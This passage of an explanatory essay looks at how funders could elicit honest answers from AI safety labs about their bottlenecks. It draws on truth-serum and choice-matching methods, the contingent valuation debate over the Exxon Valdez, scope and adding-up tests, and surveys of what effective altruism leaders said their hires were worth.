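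ln(actual share giving the answer ÷ average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. Suppose 40% of researchers say "ideas" and the average prediction was 20%. Each of them scores ln 2, or about 0.69. If 45% say "talent" and the average prediction was 60%, each of those scores about −0.29. People can reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. A researcher who really believes the field lacks ideas will therefore expect that answer to be more common than others predict, and will expect to score best by giving it.

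*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which uses the serum to train language models, describes two situations, taken from Prelec, in which the reward for honesty shrinks. One is when everyone already knows how common each answer is, as they might after reading last year's survey. The other is when people give the same answer for different reasons, as they do when they answer "talent".

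The evidence that such procedures work is weak. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviewed more than 25 of them and found that most supposed tests of the truth serum told people that honesty would pay without explaining how. Telling people this does seem to help. In one experiment, people said they would give away 77% of their earnings in a hypothetical donation, while those told that honesty would pay said 47%, close to the 44% people gave when the donation was real. But Lehmann notes that what people were told may be false, because honesty is sure to pay only if everyone else is honest too.

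In a repeated game using a related procedure, participants soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more. People paid a flat fee were more truthful. Alignment researchers often know one another, so they might coordinate more easily than strangers.

A more basic problem is that these procedures assume respondents care only about the reward and not about how the funder uses their answers. If an answer raises a lab's chance of a $300,000 grant by one percentage point, it is worth $3,000 to the lab, which a $50 bonus for honesty won't outweigh.

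*Choice-matching* is a newer procedure that ties an unverifiable answer to a real choice. Zawojska and Krawczyk (2026), in *Choice-matching for incentive-compatible elicitation of stated preferences*, tried it on Warsaw residents. Participants first divided 1,000 zlotys (about €220) between themselves and a charity that plants forests. They then said how much extra tax they would pay for solar panels. For a few randomly chosen people, the experimenters would apply the average split chosen by participants who had named a similar tax. Someone who exaggerated their enthusiasm for solar panels could therefore be grouped with generous people and keep less of the money.

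Participants named significantly higher taxes under choice-matching than in an ordinary survey. Nobody knows what they would really have paid, so we can't tell whether the higher figures were more accurate. Under choice-matching, 58% said they definitely understood the instructions, compared with 81% in the ordinary survey.

A funder could ask labs to divide real money instead of asking a hypothetical question. Suppose a foundation first chooses which labs to support, promises each $100,000, and only then asks them to divide the money between salaries and compute. The answer no longer affects the chance of a grant, so a lab that needs to hire someone has no reason to ask for GPUs instead.

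This works only if each lab gets the split it asked for. If the foundation averages the answers to set one policy for everybody, directors again have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose ten directors give answers that average 30% for compute, and an eleventh wants the policy to be 40%. Answering "40%" would bring the average to about 31%, while answering "100%" would bring it to about 36%. The foundation could remove this temptation by using the median, because a director who wants more than the median can't raise it by asking for even more.

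To save money, the foundation could survey 200 labs and carry out the splits of five chosen at random. But if it also used all 200 answers to plan its budget, labs would again have a reason to skew them. Vossler and colleagues show that combining a real payment with wider influence on policy can, in theory, break incentive compatibility. In Quebec this didn't seem to matter, probably because participants cared more about the money they might pay that day than about a distant policy. Labs with a 2.5% chance of getting their split might care more about influencing the foundation's budget.

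### Why researchers may be honest anyway

Many alignment researchers and their funders want the same thing, and Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts that they can therefore tell each other more. The researcher in the earlier example values a hire at 100 and compute at 40. Suppose any grant she wins would otherwise go to another lab that would get 90 from it. If she cares about that lab's work as much as her own, naming compute is worth 0.6 × (40 − 90) = −30 to her, while naming a hire is worth 0.1 × (100 − 90) = 1. She will therefore truthfully name the hire, even without a special procedure to encourage honesty.

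People who share a goal may still disagree about how to reach it. Lehmann gives the example of a policy adviser who misleads a decision-maker to get what the adviser thinks is a better policy. A researcher convinced that her approach is the most likely to prevent a catastrophe may feel justified in exaggerating its needs, perhaps more so than one who only wants a bigger team.

Reputation should also discourage false answers in a field with few large funders. A lab that asks for compute and then leaves it idle will have trouble getting funding next year. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) models people who send free messages alongside others that are costly to falsify. For a lab, these might be a survey answer and a usage log. But a funder can check much more easily whether a lab used its compute than whether a hire would have been better. The researcher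 who named compute could use every GPU-hour, produce her 40 units of value and keep an excellent reputation. Reputation therefore probably does more to stop labs from inventing a shortage than to stop them from naming their second-worst shortage instead of their worst.

People also seem to be less calculating than the theory assumes. Among the 55 people in Quebec who didn't have to pay, only one reported changing a vote after considering how others might vote. Vossler and colleagues suspect that the task was too complicated, and the policy process too obscure, for people to see which false answer would help them. Funders who are vague about how they will use a survey may benefit from the same confusion. A foundation that explains exactly how it will use the answers may get more careful ones, but it also shows researchers which answers would help them.

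Anonymous surveys with no money attached avoid much of this. A lab can't win a grant with an answer that nobody can trace to it, although researchers as a group can still gain if the results persuade a government to buy GPUs. But Lehmann notes that working out what one believes takes effort, and respondents with nothing to gain from a better answer have no selfish reason to make that effort. CSET's respondents spent about 15 seconds on each question. Voltaire, Boto-García and Leplat surveyed 927 French residents about tourism for *Policy Consequentiality in Tourism Discrete Choice Experiments*. They found that people who believed more strongly that their answers would affect policy engaged more with the choices and paid more attention to cost. An anonymous survey may therefore work best for facts that a director can recall quickly, such as how long the last vacancy stayed open.

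## The dispute over contingent valuation

Some economists suspect that people who answer valuation surveys often have no value in mind until an interviewer asks for one, and then make it up. Economists have argued about this for more than thirty years, largely because of an oil spill. If researchers do the same when asked about their bottlenecks, a funder can't repair the answers by correcting for exaggeration or rewarding honesty, because there is no underlying view to recover, as there is when a lab exaggerates a real need for compute.

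### The Exxon Valdez

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled more than 250,000 barrels of crude. The oil reached 1,300 miles of shoreline and killed about 250,000 birds and 2,800 otters. The state of Alaska wanted to know how much the American public had lost. Most Americans would never visit the Sound, but many might still have paid something to keep it clean. Economists call this *passive use value*. Market prices don't measure it, so the state paid for a contingent valuation survey.

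Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (1992), in *A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values*, estimated that Americans would pay about $3 billion to avoid another spill like the Exxon Valdez. Jerry Hausman and two colleagues counted only lost recreation and put the damage at $3.8 million. Catherine Kling, Daniel Phaneuf and Jinhua Zhao reviewed the dispute in a *Journal of Economic Perspectives* symposium (2012). They point out that both teams knew they had measured different things, and that almost all of the gap comes from passive use value. They give the survey estimate as $4.9 billion, citing the version that Carson, Mitchell and colleagues published in 2003 as *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*.

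Alaska shared its results with Exxon, and the two sides settled for about $3 billion. The match with the survey is less impressive than it looks because, by Carson's account, Exxon spent about $2 billion of the settlement on response and restoration, and only about $1 billion on damage to natural resources.

Exxon had also sponsored research in case of a trial and presented it at a conference that concluded contingent valuation was unreliable. Carson's review of scope tests, *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, lists Hausman, Peter Diamond, Daniel Kahneman and Daniel McFadden among those who later testified for oil and chemical companies. Carson had led the economic part of the government's damage assessment. Portney (1994), in *The Contingent Valuation Debate*, called the battle "spirited (and occasionally mean-spirited)".

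The testimony was for a panel that the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had set up under Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, both Nobel laureates. A 1990 law had made oil companies liable for lost passive use value, and NOAA had to decide how to measure it. Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, concluded that careful surveys could give estimates "reliable enough to be the starting point of a judicial process", but they attached strict conditions. For a lawsuit, professional interviewers should question people in person and ask them to vote yes or no at a stated price. The answers also had to change with the size of the damage.

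The panel cited only five studies that compared survey answers with real payments or prices, and it concluded that surveys tend to overstate what people would pay. NOAA later proposed halving survey estimates.

### The case that respondents invent their answers

Diamond and Hausman (1994), in *Is Some Number Better than No Number?*, were not persuaded. Where no market exists, they argued, the only way to check a survey is to see whether its answers are consistent with one another, and they knew of no survey that had passed. They blamed a lack of preferences rather than poor survey methods, and so expected little improvement. In 2012 Hausman called the method "hopeless". The argument goes roughly like this:

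1. People who have a settled value for something will give consistent answers about it, and will pay about what they say.
2. People say they would pay more than they do, by amounts that vary too much to correct.
3. They demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it.
4. They offer about the same for a little of something as for a lot.
5. So most respondents have no settled value, and invent one when asked.
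6. Cost-benefit analysis adds up people's settled values, so it has no use for invented ones.

Hausman rejects NOAA's division of survey values by two to correct for overstatement, because he sees no reason why one correction should suit every good, survey and type of respondent. For things people use, such as fishing sites, economists can compare survey answers with what people spend on travel. Carson describes a review of 83 studies containing 616 such comparisons. The survey values were lower on average, at 0.89 times the value implied by behaviour, and the median ratio was 0.75. But Carson admits that the published ratios tend to be either close to one or very large, so either side can pick results it likes.

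In another kind of experiment, experimenters tell each participant what a project is worth to them, for example by promising $8 if the group funds it, and then compare hypothetical votes with those values. Kling and colleagues report that the votes and values generally match across the group. Overstatement appears when people have to consult their own preferences about a real good. This gives Hausman some support, since people seem better able to report a value they already know than one they must first work out.

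### Paying for something and giving it up

*Willingness to pay* is the most someone would give to get something, and *willingness to accept* is the least they would take to go without it. Simple economic theory predicts that the two will be close. In one early survey, people who had hunted waterfowl along the Pacific coast in 1967 said they would have paid an average of $247 more for a season's hunting, but wanted $1,044 to give it up.

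*Behavioral Anomalies in Contingent Values and Actual Choices* (2016) documents this gap, and others like it, in real transactions as well as surveys. In a 1984 experiment, half the participants could pay $2 to keep a lottery ticket, and 50% of them did. The other half got the ticket free and could sell it for $2. About half of them would have sold if they had valued it as the first group did, but 76% refused. A later review of 201 ratios found that willingness to accept averaged 7.17 times willingness to pay, with a median of 2.60. It found no statistically significant difference in the size of the gap between real and hypothetical choices.

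So surveys don't seem to cause the gap. Theorists have also shown that a large gap can be rational when nothing else can replace what someone is losing, as with a stretch of wild coast. Hausman answers that the source of the gap doesn't matter. If people weigh losses more heavily than gains, he says, nobody has worked out how to do cost-benefit analysis with their answers, because the compensation owed to the losers may exceed everything the winners gain. He seems right that this problem remains, but an analyst who used real lottery-ticket sales would have it too, so it is a weak reason to reject surveys in particular.

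### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

A *scope test* checks whether people would pay more for more of a good. Researchers randomly split respondents into groups and describe a different amount of the good to each, so that nobody can adjust an answer to be consistent with an earlier one.

The best-known failure of contingent valuation appears in the volume of Exxon's research. Shoppers in a mall were asked what they would pay to save birds from dying in oil. One group was asked about 2,000 birds, another about 20,000 and a third about 200,000, and all three said they would pay about the same. This suggests that their answers expressed a general feeling about birds rather than the value of saving a particular number.

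Carson replies that the questionnaire also described the deaths as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population. An ecologist might see little difference between these. When another economist repeated the study in a mall with shares of 1% and 10%, people were willing to pay significantly more to prevent the larger loss.

This reply works well if people care about bird populations, but less well if they care about individual birds, since 200,000 deaths are then a hundred times as bad as 2,000. Carson argues in the same essay that the public can suffer a loss from knowing that animals were oiled, even if their population recovers. By that reasoning, the shoppers should have offered more for the larger number of birds.

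Later surveys have done better. Carson counted 30 split-sample tests in which people did respond to scope. In two large face-to-face surveys, one on DDT deposits off Los Angeles and one on an Australian conservation area, people would pay almost twice as much for the larger programme. Kling and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to more specific descriptions of what people would get and how they would pay.

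Hausman thinks these passes prove little, because nobody knows how much more people *should* pay. Diamond and Hausman had proposed a stricter *adding-up test*. Researchers ask one group what they would pay for a cup of coffee, a second what they would pay for a doughnut if they already had the coffee, and a third what they would pay for both. The first two amounts should add up to about the third.

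Hausman and a colleague ran this test on a survey that Carson had helped design for a legal case in Australia, in which Hausman was a paid consultant. They asked three groups of 200 cable subscribers what they would pay to keep receiving the ordinary free channels through their cable service.

| What the group was offered | Average monthly value |
|---|---|
| Three channels | $2.96 |
| Two more channels, already having the first three | $1.64 |
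| All five channels | $2.81 |

The parts add up to $4.60, 64% more than the whole. The three channels were worth slightly more than all five, although with groups this small that could be chance.

The survey company also had to repeat the original survey because it had failed to revisit people who weren't at home, and it made small changes to the wording. In the first round, 39% more people said they would pay $7.50 a month than in the second. Hausman thinks the only important change was that the second group also saw the yearly price ($90 for a monthly fee of $7.50). The court gave the survey no weight and set the fee at 22.5 cents a month.

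Supporters have two replies to failures like this. Carson says people find it hard to imagine that they already have the first part of a good and have paid for it. Hausman answers that people who can't imagine this can't be trusted to answer the original survey either, because it also depends on imagination. The second, stronger reply is that people also fail the test when they spend real money. *Behavioral Anomalies in Contingent Values and Actual Choices* describes an experiment in which students bought coffee, pizza and dessert under rules that made honest bids their best choice. Their bids failed the adding-up test in three out of four cases. Anyone who takes failure as proof that people have no preferences about oil spills would therefore have to conclude that these students had no preferences about the food.

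Hausman accepts that shoppers make some of the same mistakes, but expects them to do better with important and repeated decisions. Kling and colleagues cite some evidence for this, from experiments in which experience reduced such mistakes and one in which people who had faced market discipline were also more consistent in later hypothetical choices.

Hausman also complains that supporters tend to dismiss each failed survey as badly designed. That defence would work for any method. Carson suggests first judging a survey by whether its questionnaire describes a credible plan, gives people the information they need and makes the consequences clear. This standard would be fairer if both sides had to judge the questionnaire before seeing the results.

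### Whether no number means zero

Even a poor survey estimate might be better than none. Carson points out that a cost-benefit analysis with no figure for passive use value treats it as zero, which is unlikely to be right. A rule that bans an activity gives whatever it protects unlimited value.

Hausman would give surveys no weight, but he would still treat the coastline as valuable. Expert agencies and Congress would decide, perhaps using estimates of what it costs to restore the habitat. The Australian court did something similar when it threw out the survey and used other evidence to set a fee. But this approach only works if someone supplies the other evidence. A foundation that has figures for GPU-hours and unfilled posts, but none for the value of thinking time, will probably spend nothing on thinking time unless someone at the meeting objects.

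Kling and colleagues note that a lower bound is sometimes enough to decide whether a project is worth its cost. If a cluster costs $1 million and the most cautious reading of a survey gives it a value of $1.5 million, the foundation doesn't need to know whether the true value is $2 million or $5 million. They conclude that in most cases a carefully constructed number is now more useful than none, which they describe as a weaker claim than calling the method valid. Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013) reviewed Hausman's criticisms in *From Hopeless to Curious* and argued that dismissing the method was unwarranted, but that much work remained.

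New guidelines for such surveys, published in 2017, are broader than the panel's. They cover health as well as the environment, and they include surveys in which people choose among several options. They also consider how governments reuse estimates from one survey in decisions about something else. A foundation does the same if it applies CSET's 2022 results for AI researchers in general to alignment labs in 2026.

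Economists have continued to study overstatement and incentives, including in Atozou and colleagues' 2020 meta-analysis and the 2026 choice-matching experiment in Warsaw. Neither study answers the objection that people invent their values. The OECD says contingent valuation remains controversial despite thousands of studies and wide use in policy.

### How researchers differ from the public

Alignment researchers use compute and work with colleagues every day, whereas few people who valued Prince William Sound had ever seen it. This familiarity should make their answers more reliable, since survey values came closest to behaviour for things people use. But the Australian subscribers also knew their television channels well, and they had never had to decide how much those channels were worth separately. Similarly, a researcher on a free university cluster may use GPUs all day without ever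 having weighed 10,000 GPU-hours against part of a salary, while a lab that pays a monthly cloud bill has had practice with such trade-offs.

Researchers find it harder to get practice at valuing ideas, because nobody sells them, and at judging the field as a whole. A doctoral student who says what limits alignment research in general is judging something almost as far from their own experience as the Alaskan coast.

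The gap between what labs would pay for a resource and what they would accept to lose it could also mislead a funder. Suppose a lab would give up $20,000 of its grant for another 10,000 GPU-hours. If the foundation proposes to take away 10,000 of the lab's existing hours, and the median ratio of 2.60 applies, the lab will ask for $52,000, even if it could rent replacements at $2 an hour for $20,000. A foundation that wants to move money from compute to salaries will hear mostly from labs facing a cut, and should expect them to put a higher value on compute than they did when they applied for it.

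The surveys also differ in how much time people spent answering. The Exxon questionnaire ran to 39 pages, plus 14 pages of maps and photographs and 10 of cards and figures. The Australian interviews took ten minutes. CSET's respondents spent about 15 seconds a question and had to rate the importance of "large amounts of compute", which could mean eight GPUs to one person and 8,000 to another. Kling and colleagues report that vague descriptions have led to unreliable answers even in much longer surveys.

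A bottleneck survey can be shorter than 39 pages because researchers need less background than the public does. But it must specify how many GPU-hours are on offer, on what kind of chip, by when, and what the lab would have to give up.

### A scope test for compute

To check whether researchers are inventing their answers, a funder could ask different labs about different amounts of compute. It would offer each lab an extra 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 GPU-hours, chosen at random, and ask how much more research the lab could do with them next year. If the average answer is about the same for all three amounts, the labs may just be saying that they like compute.

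They may also be telling the truth. The table gives the correct answers for four cases from earlier: the million-dollar lab, whose $100,000 compute budget buys 50,000 GPU-hours at $2 each; the two labs with fixed recipes; and the researcher who has time for only one project and would need 50,000 GPU-hours for the large one.

| Who answers | Extra 1,000 | Extra 10,000 | Extra 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
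| Million-dollar lab | 0.6% more output | 5.6% | 39% |
| Lab A, short of people | 0 experiments | 0 | 0 |
| Lab B, short of compute | 1 experiment | 8 | 8 |
| Researcher with a large project in mind | 0 points | 0 | 4 |

The first row comes from the Cobb-Douglas formula. With staff fixed, an extra *q* GPU-hours multiplies output by (1 + *q* ÷ 50,000)^0.3, so a hundred times as much extra compute is worth about 65 times as much to this lab. Lab B gains nothing beyond the first 8,000 hours because it runs out of researchers. The researcher gains nothing until she has enough compute for the large project. A funder who rejected everyone whose answers didn't rise steadily would therefore reject honest people.

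The adding-up test avoids this problem. Some labs would value 10,000 extra GPU-hours, others would value a further 90,000, assuming they already had the first 10,000, and the rest would value all 100,000. For Lab B, the answers should be 8, 0 and 8. For the researcher they should be 0, 4 and 4, and for the million-dollar lab 5.6%, 33.4% and 39% of its current output. The first two answers should add up to the third, whatever the lab's needs. A director who answers "about five more experiments" to any offer of compute would fail the test, because the first two answers would add up to ten and the third would be five.

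If the funder asks for answers in money, it can also check them against market prices. If a lab can rent 1,000 GPU-hours for $2,000 but says it would give up $20,000 of its grant for them, its answer doesn't measure how much it values GPU-hours.

Finding enough respondents would be difficult. By the rough count in the grantmaking dispute, about 1,400 people work on AI safety. If they responded at CSET's rate of 1.7%, each of the three groups would have about eight people. The funder could instead ask every lab about all the amounts, but then directors could see the pattern and make their answers fit it. The order of the amounts would also matter, so the funder should at least randomise it. *Behavioral Anomalies in Contingent Values and Actual Choices* describes an experiment with real money in which people bid an average of C$2.40 for a pack of orange juice when it came first, and C$1.67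 when it came after larger bundles that included it.

Nobody seems to have tried such a test on a bottleneck survey. Like the home-internet check in the survey of professors, it would miss a lab that doubled every answer. It would also miss an honest mistake that a director made consistently.

The same method would work for other inputs, for example by comparing answers for one engineer and for five. It may be most useful for thinking time, because funders have little other evidence about it. If a researcher would give up $20,000 of her grant for a month without other duties, and the same amount for a year, her answers probably show only that she wants some time to think.

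## A test case: what leaders said their hires were worth

In 2017 and 2018 the careers charity 80,000 Hours ran surveys that came close to a contingent valuation of talent. They asked leaders of organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, how much money would make up for losing a recent hire. Many answered in the millions of dollars. Yet the same organisations hired slowly and turned away applicants who looked qualified, and in 2019 people in the movement were still arguing about why.

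### The question and the answers

80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) reports answers from 38 people, most of whom took the survey at a leaders' meeting in Oakland, California. The respondents included staff from DeepMind, AI Impacts, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a technical AI safety group. 80,000 Hours' next survey, *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), had 37 respondents, including one each from OpenAI and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

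AI safety staff were a minority, though. In a discussion of the 2017 80,000 Hours survey, one respondent sorted the organisations by cause and counted 12.5 people working on the long-term future (which includes AI), 14 on building the movement or on several causes at once, and 4.5 on poverty or animals. 80,000 Hours kept individual answers private and published no separate valuations for AI safety organisations.

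In 2018 leaders had to say how much compensation they would need to receive that day to be indifferent to "a typical recent Senior/Junior hire" having to "stop working for you or anyone for the next 3 years". The 2017 question was about a hire "not having been available for you or anyone to hire" for a further three years. The words "or anyone" rule out the possibility that the person takes an equally useful job elsewhere.

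| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Junior hire, median | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| Junior hire, mean | $1.3 million | $1.05 million |
| Senior hire, median | $1 million | $3 million |
| Senior hire, mean | $8.2 million | $7.4 million |

These are the figures 80,000 Hours gave in 2018. Its original report had slightly lower means for 2017, of $1.2 million and $7.6 million. Without one extreme answer, the $7.6 million would have been $3.6 million. About 24 people answered, so the extreme answer must have been roughly $100 million. In 2018, nine of the 27 leaders who valued a senior hire wanted at least $10 million, and about a tenth would have accepted $380,000 or less.

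Most of these hires were not necessarily researchers. Typical senior roles were director of operations, director of research and chief executive, and typical junior ones were research assistant, events organiser, administrator and web developer. In a separate question, 80,000 Hours asked what Open Philanthropy should pay to add someone who could get a technical safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI. The median of 18 answers was $2.5 million.

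That sum covers a whole career, but another answer lets us compare it with the three-year figures. The median leader thought one good hire now was worth two in two years, which implies an annual discount rate of 41%. At that rate, a three-year delay removes about 65% of a career's value, or $1.6 million out of $2.5 million. This falls between the medians for junior and senior hires, so the answers are roughly consistent. That is only mildly reassuring, because 80,000 Hours had serious doubts about the discount rates.

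### Few jobs and many rejections

80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?*, a set of notes from May 2019, estimated that about 20 organisations had only 20 to 40 openings a year between them. They accepted fewer than 10% of applications, and sometimes far fewer. These numbers seem low if a leader would want $450,000 to give up a junior employee, because such a leader might be expected to look hard for another.

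*After one year of applying for EA jobs* is a pseudonymous account of 20 applications to effective altruism organisations in 12 months, none of which led to an offer. The applicant may not have been weak. If every application had a 5% chance of success, more than a third of people who applied 20 times would get no offers.

One critic of the figures was recruiting for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, and had to reject people it would have liked to hire. This critic felt short of money and managers, not good applicants, and worried about growing too fast. Another critic thought "talent bottleneck" was the wrong term when organisations lacked the capacity to use more people.

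Organisations could also have offered higher pay. When 80,000 Hours asked about this in 2017, one leader guessed that paying 50% more might increase hiring by about 10% and raise total costs by about 30%, since existing staff would get rises too. An organisation that spends $2 million a year and hires five people would then pay $600,000 for half an extra hire, or $1.2 million for each one. Even a leader who valued junior staff at the 2018 mean of $1.05 million might reasonably leave salaries alone. However, the leader who made the guess also hoped that better-paid staff would be 5–10% more productive. Another leader thought that enough people could eventually do the work, and that the bottleneck was training them and coming to trust them.

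### Were the leaders just guessing?

80,000 Hours thinks it fairly likely that the valuations were wrong, because most leaders seem to have spent only a couple of minutes on them. In 2017, many answered one of the harder questions with 1/x instead of x. Leaders can quickly imagine losing a hire, but they need longer to work out how colleagues would cover for that person, what the person's manager would do with the spare time, and what the compensation could buy. Leaders may also overrate people they chose themselves.

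The similar results in 2018 don't prove that the 2017 figures were right, because 80,000 Hours asked much the same group nearly the same question, and some of them had probably read the 2017 figures.

But large figures could make sense for some organisations. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, had about 25 employees and directed around $100 million a year. An employee who made its recommendations 3% more effective would add the equivalent of $9 million over three years. This argument is harder to make for an alignment lab, because nobody knows how much its research is worth in dollars.

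### When extra money is worth little

A leader's answer also depends on what the organisation could do with the compensation. Suppose two labs would each lose ten units of research if a particular engineer left. One is poor and could produce twenty more units with another $1 million. The other has a generous donor and has already paid for its best projects, so another $1 million would produce only one more unit.

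The engineer does equally useful work at both labs, but the poor lab would want $500,000 for the engineer and the rich lab $10 million, because the poor lab has a much better use for money. A funder who took these sums as the value of engineers would wrongly conclude that the rich lab needed one 20 times as badly.

In principle, the rich lab's director should have considered passing the compensation on to the poor lab, which would have lowered the answer to $500,000. 80,000 Hours doubts that leaders consistently did this, since the question was about compensation to them. Leaving out this step probably explains some of the largest answers. In 2018 leaders rated themselves 2.8 out of 4 for talent constraints and only 1.5 for funding constraints, so many of them apparently had little urgent need for another million dollars.

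Leaders' answers to a 2017 survey question about good done, rather than dollars, support this explanation. On average, they thought they could do 36% more good over three years with twice the funding, and 48% more with twice the pool of talent. The expected gain from talent was still larger, but by much less than the multimillion-dollar valuations might suggest.

### Keeping someone and finding someone

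Leaders were valuing people they had already found, trained and learnt to trust. Hiring a new applicant is much riskier. After recruiting research analysts in 2018, Open Philanthropy reported that it usually couldn't tell who would be a good fit until about two months into an in-person trial.

The question's designer asked about past hires because leaders could say how they valued someone today. If asked what they had expected before hiring that person, they would probably give today's opinion anyway, and they would find it hard to predict how well a future search would go. In the later debate, the designer accepted that the framing had probably been a mistake, because valuing a past hire was much more different from valuing a future one than most readers realised.

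Suppose a trained junior employee will do work worth $600,000 over three years, after subtracting their salary, and will take up $150,000 worth of managers' time. Losing them would cost the organisation $450,000, which was the median answer leaders gave in 2018.

To replace or add to its junior staff, the organisation must spend $100,000 of senior staff time on a search. Half of its recruits work out. These need extra training, so they take up $250,000 of managers' time and leave a gain of $350,000. The other half produce nothing and still take up $150,000. The expected value of a search is

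0.5 × $350,000 − 0.5 × $150,000 − $100,000 = $0.

The leader could therefore demand $450,000 for the junior employee and see no reason to advertise for another.

The cost of hiring explains slow hiring better than it explains the valuations. A cost of a few hundred thousand dollars could account for most of what leaders wanted for a junior hire, but not most of the $3 million they wanted for a senior one. One of the designer's colleagues also doubted that this cost was the main reason for the high figures.

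### The price of a manager's time

When managers are busy, small differences between applicants can matter a great deal. 80,000 Hours imagines three candidates who would produce work worth $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 a year. Each would take up $100,000 of a manager's time, so their net contributions would be $50,000, $10,000 and nothing. The best candidate's work is worth 36% more than the next best's, but the net contribution is five times as large. An organisation could reasonably try very hard to hire that candidate and still reject a competent applicant.

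During the debate, a defender of the survey argued that a shortage of management capacity makes past hires even more valuable. That seems right, but it also makes the figures misleading. If an organisation can train only one person a year, anyone it has already trained becomes very valuable, so its leader puts a high price on a junior employee even though the shortage is of trainers.

A critic asked what the managers would do with their time if they didn't hire. If a recruit would add $1 million but take up senior staff time that could otherwise add $950,000, the organisation gains only $50,000 by hiring. An applicant who could instead earn a high salary elsewhere and donate $200,000 would do more good by donating, even though the leader could truthfully say that the hire added $1 million.

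### The genie

80,000 Hours drafted a replacement question that deals with several of these problems. In it, a genie offers to create a new applicant who is better than the next-best one by the same percentage as the leader's last hire appeared to be before the organisation made its decision. Alternatively, the genie will distribute $X among whichever organisations the leader names. The leader has to say what value of X would make the two offers equally good.

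The leader now has to value an applicant who is still unproven, and can send the money wherever it would do the most good. Both options are gains, so the answer also isn't affected by the gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept.

80,000 Hours recognised that a more complicated question is harder to answer by intuition, which could make the answers less reliable. One critic wanted it to drop such valuations because leaders never face this choice. The critic suggested asking instead how hard jobs were to fill and how salaries compared with those elsewhere. Leaders could answer these questions much more easily, but a funder couldn't directly compare the answers with the price of compute.

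### The 2024 survey

David Moss and Willem Sleegers of Rethink Priorities tried again at the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for people who run or support effective altruism organisations. They surveyed 25 attendees and published the results in January 2025. The organisers had invited people with a particular focus on branding and funding, so the attendees were probably even less typical of AI safety labs than the groups surveyed earlier.

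Moss and Sleegers asked leaders to imagine an ordinary hiring round and say how much compensation they would need to be indifferent about getting their second-choice candidate instead of their first. They asked the same about leaving the role unfilled. They also asked what sum, paid to the movement as a whole, would be worth as much as gaining a person with the same lifetime potential as a typical hire. The table compares the average answers with those from 2018.

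| What leaders valued | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| First choice over second choice (2024) | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Filling the role over leaving it empty (2024) | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| A similar person joining the movement (2024) | $2,037,500 | $7,308,333 |
| Not losing a recent hire for three years (2018) | $1,050,000 | $7,400,000 |

The value leaders put on filling a role in 2024 was about three-quarters lower than the 2018 figures, but hires may not have lost that much value, because the 2018 leaders were answering a different question. They were imagining the loss of an existing employee for three years, with no chance of that person working elsewhere, and they made no allowance for a replacement. Moss and Sleegers give these four differences as reasons why their 2024 figures are lower.

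The change of wording could easily account for the whole fall. Among the 2024 respondents, the average value of a junior hire was 23 times as high on the movement question as on the comparison between first and second choices, and the value of a senior hire was 16 times as high. The fall since 2018 was only about fourfold for junior hires and fivefold for senior ones. The 2024 answers don't contradict one another, since a whole career is worth more than the gain from hiring a slightly better candidate, but any of them could appear in a headline as "the value of a hire".

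Nobody asked the 2024 group the old question, so we can't be sure that the change in wording explains the whole difference. The respondents were also different people, and if their organisations were shorter of money than those in 2018, they would have asked for less compensation for losing equally useful staff. A future survey could separate these effects by giving the old wording to a random half of its respondents.

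The new questions help explain why organisations reject good people. On average, the advantage of the first-choice candidate was about a third of the value of filling the role at all, so leaders thought well of their second choices too. But the median value of a second-choice junior candidate was only $95,000, which Moss and Sleegers think may be close to the cost of making the hire. The wording left open whether leaders had already subtracted that cost. If they had, they should usually hire their second choice, but otherwise many would do about as well to leave the job empty.

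Moss and Sleegers calculated the value of a second-choice candidate by subtracting one answer from another. If they had also asked for that value directly, they could have run an adding-up test. One respondent suggested similar consistency checks for other parts of the survey, but Moss replied that many people already thought the survey was too long.

Respondents had 30 minutes to answer all the questions, and some found the valuations rushed and very difficult. Moss noted that several wordings over the years had all produced high figures. If those figures were misleading, he thought it was more likely because respondents wanted to give a socially desirable answer than because they were confused. Clearer wording would do little about that, because a leader who wants to praise the team can give a high figure however the question is worded.

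### Room for another $86 million

Rethink Priorities also asked leaders how large a one-year grant they would request from a new funder that would support them until an extra dollar was less than half as cost-effective as it is now. The average was $7.8 million and the median $5 million. Together, the organisations (11 of them, judging by the average) could use $86.25 million. Moss and Sleegers left out one very large answer from someone who planned to pass the money on to similar organisations, because including it would have counted the same money twice.

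The cut-off makes this question better than asking how much money an organisation could use, but leaders can answer it accurately only if they know how fast their returns diminish. Suppose an organisation spends $2 million a year. If the good it does grows with the square root of its budget, an extra dollar becomes half as useful when the budget has quadrupled, so the correct answer is $6 million more. If every doubling of the budget adds the same amount of good, the correct answer is $2 million more. Few leaders will know which of these patterns fits their organisation better.

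The $86 million also looks high if organisations find it hard to absorb people. At an assumed $200,000 per employee, it would pay for about 430 more staff, or 39 at each organisation, within a year. Leaders may have been thinking of other spending, such as advertising, events or grants, so a funder would need to ask them. A funder might also decide that spending half as effective as today's wasn't worth supporting.

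### Talent that uses up managers and talent that adds to them

No later survey seems to have put dollar values on AI safety hires. The closest successor is a 2025 survey of 38 AI safety leaders by Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports that organisations struggled to find good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who knew about AI. A funder could do more with those answers than with a $3 million valuation of an unspecified senior hire.

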